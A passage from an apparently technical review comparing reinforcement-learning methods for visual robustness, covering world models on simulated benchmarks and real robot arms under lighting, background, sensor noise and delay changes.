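VIGOR encodes no more images than TD-MPC2, but loading and blending photographs takes time. On the same hardware, its normalised score was 0.37 below TD-MPC2's after three to four hours of training and 0.12 below after 24 hours. StarWM needed 94 GPU-hours per task for three seeds with ordered video, similar to DreamerV3's 104, while R2-Dreamer needed 26 because it has no decoder. VIBES has to train an adversary that the finished agent doesn't use. The adversary has 1.87 million parameters, compared with 0.30 million in the part of the world model that predicts the next representation.

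VIBES also depends on one reward function, which Freed and colleagues list as a limitation. If a walker earned reward only for its speed, the encoder could discard the position of a nearby ball, and a new task of kicking the ball would then require a new representation. StarWM can learn without a reward, but it then has to infer what matters from what the agent controls or what stays steady over time. On Ball in Cup Catch, where the ball moves only because the cup moves, it scored about 100 with either kind of video. Adding reward prediction raised that to about 300 but also tied the maps to the task. With VIGOR, the alterations its designers choose determine what the agent learns to ignore. Random colour filters, for example, would be a poor choice for a task in which colour marks the target.

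None of the three methods has been shown to handle an unfamiliar camera rotation. VIGOR failed like the other methods in the test when Park and colleagues rotated the camera. It helps explain the failure that VIGOR's training images never show the agent a body from another angle, since a shift moves the whole picture by at most four pixels and a photograph leaves the body's outline in place. VIBES was trained with a moving camera, but it was tested on the same range of movement, up to 9 degrees. Zhang and colleagues changed only the background in their Control Suite tests. Park and colleagues suggest representations that account for the scene's geometry but did not test any.

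## Do these results carry over to manipulation and real robots?

Park and colleagues ran the same nine methods on the Control Suite and on Robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, so the Robosuite results provide a check on the Control Suite rankings. The tasks are opening a door, lifting a cube, placing a nut on a peg and inserting a peg into a hole. As on the Control Suite, they trained ten agents per method on clean images and tested them zero-shot.

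### The order mostly holds, but the gaps change

| Method | Control Suite rank | Robosuite mean | Door | Lifting | Nut | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 1 | 132 | 144 | 35 | 16 | 333 |
| SRM | 2 | 92 | 93 | 26 | 10 | 239 |
| SVEA | 3 | 83 | 76 | 21 | 12 | 223 |
| DreamerV3 | 6 | 64 | 35 | 24 | 3 | 195 |
| Dr. G | 8 | 54 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 201 |
| HRSSM | 5 | 45 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 167 |
| DrQ-v2 | 7 | 41 | 8 | 27 | 1 | 129 |
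| SimGRL | 4 | 40 | 1 | 22 | 1 | 137 |
| TD-MPC2 | 9 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 157 |

The top three methods are the same on both benchmarks, as is the last-place method. The rank correlation is 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. SimGRL changes rank the most, from fourth to eighth, although less than a point separates the bottom three.

VIGOR's lead over SRM grows from 3% on the Control Suite to 44% on Robosuite. This may have little to do with robot arms, because the Robosuite test changes several aspects of the scene at once, while the Control Suite test changes one at a time.

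The peg task dominates the averages and accounts for 98% of TD-MPC2's total. Every method scores at least 129 on it, including those that fail almost completely on the other tasks, so an agent may be able to earn much of that score without useful vision. Over the other three tasks, VIGOR averages 65 and TD-MPC2 about 1.

### Which low scores are failures to learn?

Here too, the clean returns appear only in graphs, but Park and colleagues tabulate how quickly each method learned the clean tasks. They counted the training episodes each method needed to reach 25%, 50% and 75% of TD-MPC2's final return, and entered the full budget of 2,000 episodes for any agent that never reached a given threshold.

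HRSSM's average is 2,000 episodes even for the 25% mark, so it never reached that mark on any task, and SimGRL's average is 1,985. Their low scores under disturbance therefore mainly reflect weak learning. TD-MPC2 learned the clean tasks about as fast as VIGOR, so its score of 40 reflects poor robustness. DrQ-v2 and SRM reached the 75% mark after 1,365 and 1,370 episodes, so most of SRM's 51-point lead is probably due to robustness, though their final clean returns may differ.

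A low average score can also hide robustness. The version of VIGOR built on DreamerV3 averaged 98 on Robosuite, well below the standard version's 132, and it scored considerably lower without disturbances. But its score hardly fell as the disturbances grew, and it had the highest interquartile mean of all methods at the two harder levels.

Findings about how to train an agent carried over to Robosuite less well than the ranking did. On the Control Suite, agents trained with shifts alone did better than agents that also had photographs blended into every image. On two Robosuite tasks, the agents trained with photographs did better, scoring 189 against 113 for shifts alone. Removing VIGOR's prediction loss cut its return by 11% on the Control Suite and by more than half on Robosuite.

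### DreamerV3 does well in front of still rooms

Realistic ManiSkill places a simulated arm in front of photographed indoor scenes. The simulator draws one of 88 scenes at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. Freed and colleagues tested two tasks, lifting a cube and turning a tap, with six seeds each for VIBES and DreamerV3. They took HRSSM's scores from its original paper.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
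|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, large | 10.5 | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without the adversarial term | 1.4 | 509 | 365 |
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 | 435 | 105 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 | 284 | 278 |

The large DreamerV3 scored higher than VIBES on both tasks, but neither difference is significant (p = 0.25 and p = 0.11). The methods may still differ in performance, since the published intervals for Turn Faucet are compatible with anything from a lead of about 20 points for VIBES to a lead of about 210 points for DreamerV3.

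On the combined benchmark of moving distractors, by contrast, the same large DreamerV3 averaged 277 against 701 for VIBES. HRSSM also beat DreamerV3 easily.

Still backgrounds are a plausible explanation. DreamerV3 has a memory, so it needs to encode the room only once per episode and can then reconstruct it from memory. A video keeps adding new detail to reconstruct. In the StarWM tests, where only the background changed, DreamerV3 averaged just 165 with ordered video, so it can fail without camera movement or colour changes. By contrast, Stone and colleagues found that SAC agents, which don't reconstruct images, learned better with moving backgrounds than with still ones.

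Model size matters too, since the small DreamerV3 scored only 105 on Turn Faucet. But size can't explain the contrast between the benchmarks, because Freed and colleagues used the large version on both. A large model may have room for both the background and the task if the background is easy enough to store.

The tasks may also suit DreamerV3. Its scores on the combined benchmark ranged from 33 to 547, so two arm tasks are a small sample. Playing videos behind the same arm would separate the effect of movement from the effect of the task.

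### How can an agent encode the room and still act well?

Freed and colleagues also measured how much background information the encoders kept. For each seed, they encoded 5,000 frames from 50 episodes and found each frame's five nearest neighbours, the frames from other episodes with the most similar representations. On Lift Cube, 41% of DreamerV3's neighbours shared the frame's background scene, against 8% for VIBES. On Turn Faucet, the figures were 41% and 6%. An encoder that ignored the background would score about 1/88, or 1.1%, so VIBES still keeps some background information.

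DreamerV3's 41% is more extreme than it looks. If the simulator draws scenes at random, the chance that at least one of the other 49 episodes has the same scene is

1 - (87/88)⁴⁹ ≈ 0.43

The remaining 57% of frames had no possible matching neighbour, so DreamerV3 scores close to the maximum the test allows. When another episode took place in the same room, the nearest frames usually came from that episode.

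An actor can still do well with such a representation. Suppose that 90 of an encoder's 100 numbers describe the room and ten describe the gripper and the cube. The distance between frames then depends mostly on the room, but the actor can learn to disregard those 90 numbers, much as SAC did with irrelevant noisy inputs. The encoder still wastes capacity on the room, and the agent may be fragile, since an unfamiliar room could also change the ten numbers the actor needs.

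### Physical robots under new light

Recent experiments on real arms often start from HIL-SERL, in which a SAC agent learns on the robot itself while a person gives demonstrations and takes over when it goes wrong. Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-to-Contact*, compared it with their own method, S2C, on six insertion tasks such as plugging in a charger. They ran 20 trials per task in each condition, which gives these totals:

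| Condition | HIL-SERL | S2C |
|---|---|---|
| Training scene, black tablecloth | 109 of 120 | 113 of 120 |
| Patterned tablecloth | 0 of 120 | 83 of 120 |
| Strong sunlight | 0 of 120 | 101 of 120 |
| Coloured light | 0 of 120 | 95 of 120 |
| Flashing light, red tablecloth | 11 of 120 | 99 of 120 |

HIL-SERL scored well in the training scene, so weak learning can't explain its collapse in the other tests. Object positions varied in all of the tests, including the one in the training scene, so the visual changes probably caused the collapse.

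S2C uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to find the target and bring the arm close. Then one policy imitates human demonstrations, and a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, corrects the first one's movements. During training, a segmentation network picks out the robot and the task's objects, and S2C replaces everything else in the image with random colours and textures.

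Replacing the background matters most. Under strong sunlight with a red tablecloth, S2C succeeded in 30 of 40 trials on two tasks. It succeeded in 22 without the vision-language model and in none without the altered backgrounds. HIL-SERL already used random crops and shifts, but these helped as little against new backgrounds as they had in simulation. S2C also failed when Qiao and colleagues swapped the charger for a black one, because its training protects more against changes around the object than against changes to the object itself.

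*RoHIL* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) varied only the lighting, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The table gives success rates at the 60% setting, from 60 trials per task and method.

| Task | HIL-SERL | RoHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory module | 43% | 100% |
| Inserting a USB plug | 50% | 100% |
| Wiping a table | 33% | 87% |
| Operating a circuit breaker | 13% | 83% |

HIL-SERL does better here than in the sunlight test by Qiao and colleagues, but the tasks differ and their experiment had nothing equivalent to a 60% shift.

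RoHIL uses a generative video model to relight recorded robot footage in four ways, then trains the policy further without using the robot. A naive version of this training harmed the policy, which succeeded in only 57% of trials on the USB task under changed light and 33% under the original light. The full method keeps many original images in the training data and penalises the network for drifting too far from the old policy. It succeeded in all 30 USB trials under each lighting condition.

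These trial counts are enough to establish the large differences. For example, a policy with a true success rate of 14% would fail 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time. But the tables give only one success rate per task and condition, without the variation across separately trained policies, so the effect of luck in training is unknown.

The results on real robots confirm the general pattern from simulation, in which agents trained in one scene can fail badly in another and suitable changes to the training images help a lot. They don't yet confirm the ranking of methods. Park and colleagues tested VIGOR only in simulation, and Freed and colleagues did the same with VIBES.

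### World-Gymnast's distractors were not on the real robot

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning inside a learned video model to train a vision-language-action policy, a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. They tested it on a real arm with ten trials per task, repeated five times. The success rate for putting a toy aubergine in a sink rose from 4% to 72%. The same policy trained in a conventional simulator reached 32%, although that simulator included a copy of the test scene. Training in the video model also worked better than training in the simulator on two of the other three tasks.

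These real-robot trials had no added distractors. Sharma and colleagues trained another version on images with extra objects edited in, but tested it only inside the video model. They give examples of how it behaves around unfamiliar objects, but no success rates. On the original tasks in the video model, this version succeeded 78% of the time, against 74% for the version trained without extra objects. The difference is small given standard errors of 2 and 3 points, and it doesn't measure robustness to distractors.

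### Sensor faults that standard tests omit

Simulated tests can use much more noise than robot builders plan for. *REAL* (2026) trained a policy for a real four-legged robot with uniform errors of up to 0.01 radians in its joint angles, a standard deviation of about 0.006. The noise in the HalfCheetah test with σ = 0.10 is about 17 times as large if it applies to raw angles in radians. *REAL*'s noise level is a training setting, not a measured sensor error, but PPO's 84% loss is probably a poor guide to the loss on robots with precise joint sensors.

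Real robots also have faults that independent Gaussian noise doesn't model, such as delay. *NavRL++* (2026), a framework for robot navigation, treats late readings and late actions separately from noise, and notes that developers often overlook delay. A joint turning at 5 radians per second moves 0.1 radians in 20 milliseconds, so a precise sensor with that delay is off by 0.1 radians. Averaging over past readings increases the error, because those readings are even older.

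Suppose the linear controller's readings are exact but arrive one step late. With k = 1, the best gain when readings arrive on time, the body swings more and more widely and V grows without limit. With k = 0.6, V settles at 2.56, compared with 1.19 without the delay.

Training can prepare a policy for delay. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026), a robot arm follows a remote operator's movements with random delays of 90 to 290 milliseconds. A policy trained in simulation had an average tracking error of 3.7 centimetres in simulation and 4.5 centimetres on the real arm.

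Actuator problems can degrade performance more than sensor problems. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, tested a boat that collects floating waste under 14 kinds of disturbance, in matched simulated and field trials. In both settings, the controller received output from a simulated camera, which made the field trials repeatable. The largest source of lost performance was an inaccurate model of how the thrusters respond. For example, the boat's electronics limited how fast the thrust could change. Batista and colleagues also stress the need to manage delays and timestamps across the boat's computers.

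Drift is an error that builds up slowly, as when a drone estimates its position by adding up its own movements. If each step adds an independent error of 1 millimetre, the typical error after 1,000 steps is √1000, or about 32 millimetres. A filter can't average this away without an outside reference. Errors that rise and fall together are also harder to average out. Averaging 25 readings cuts the typical error to a fifth if the errors are independent, but only to 72% if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

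Cameras and depth sensors have correlated errors too. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that blur best imitated the errors in an outdoor drone's depth images. The measurements varied most near the edges of close objects against a distant background. Unlike independent pixel noise, blur mixes the distances on either side of an edge, where the drone has to judge whether it can get past.
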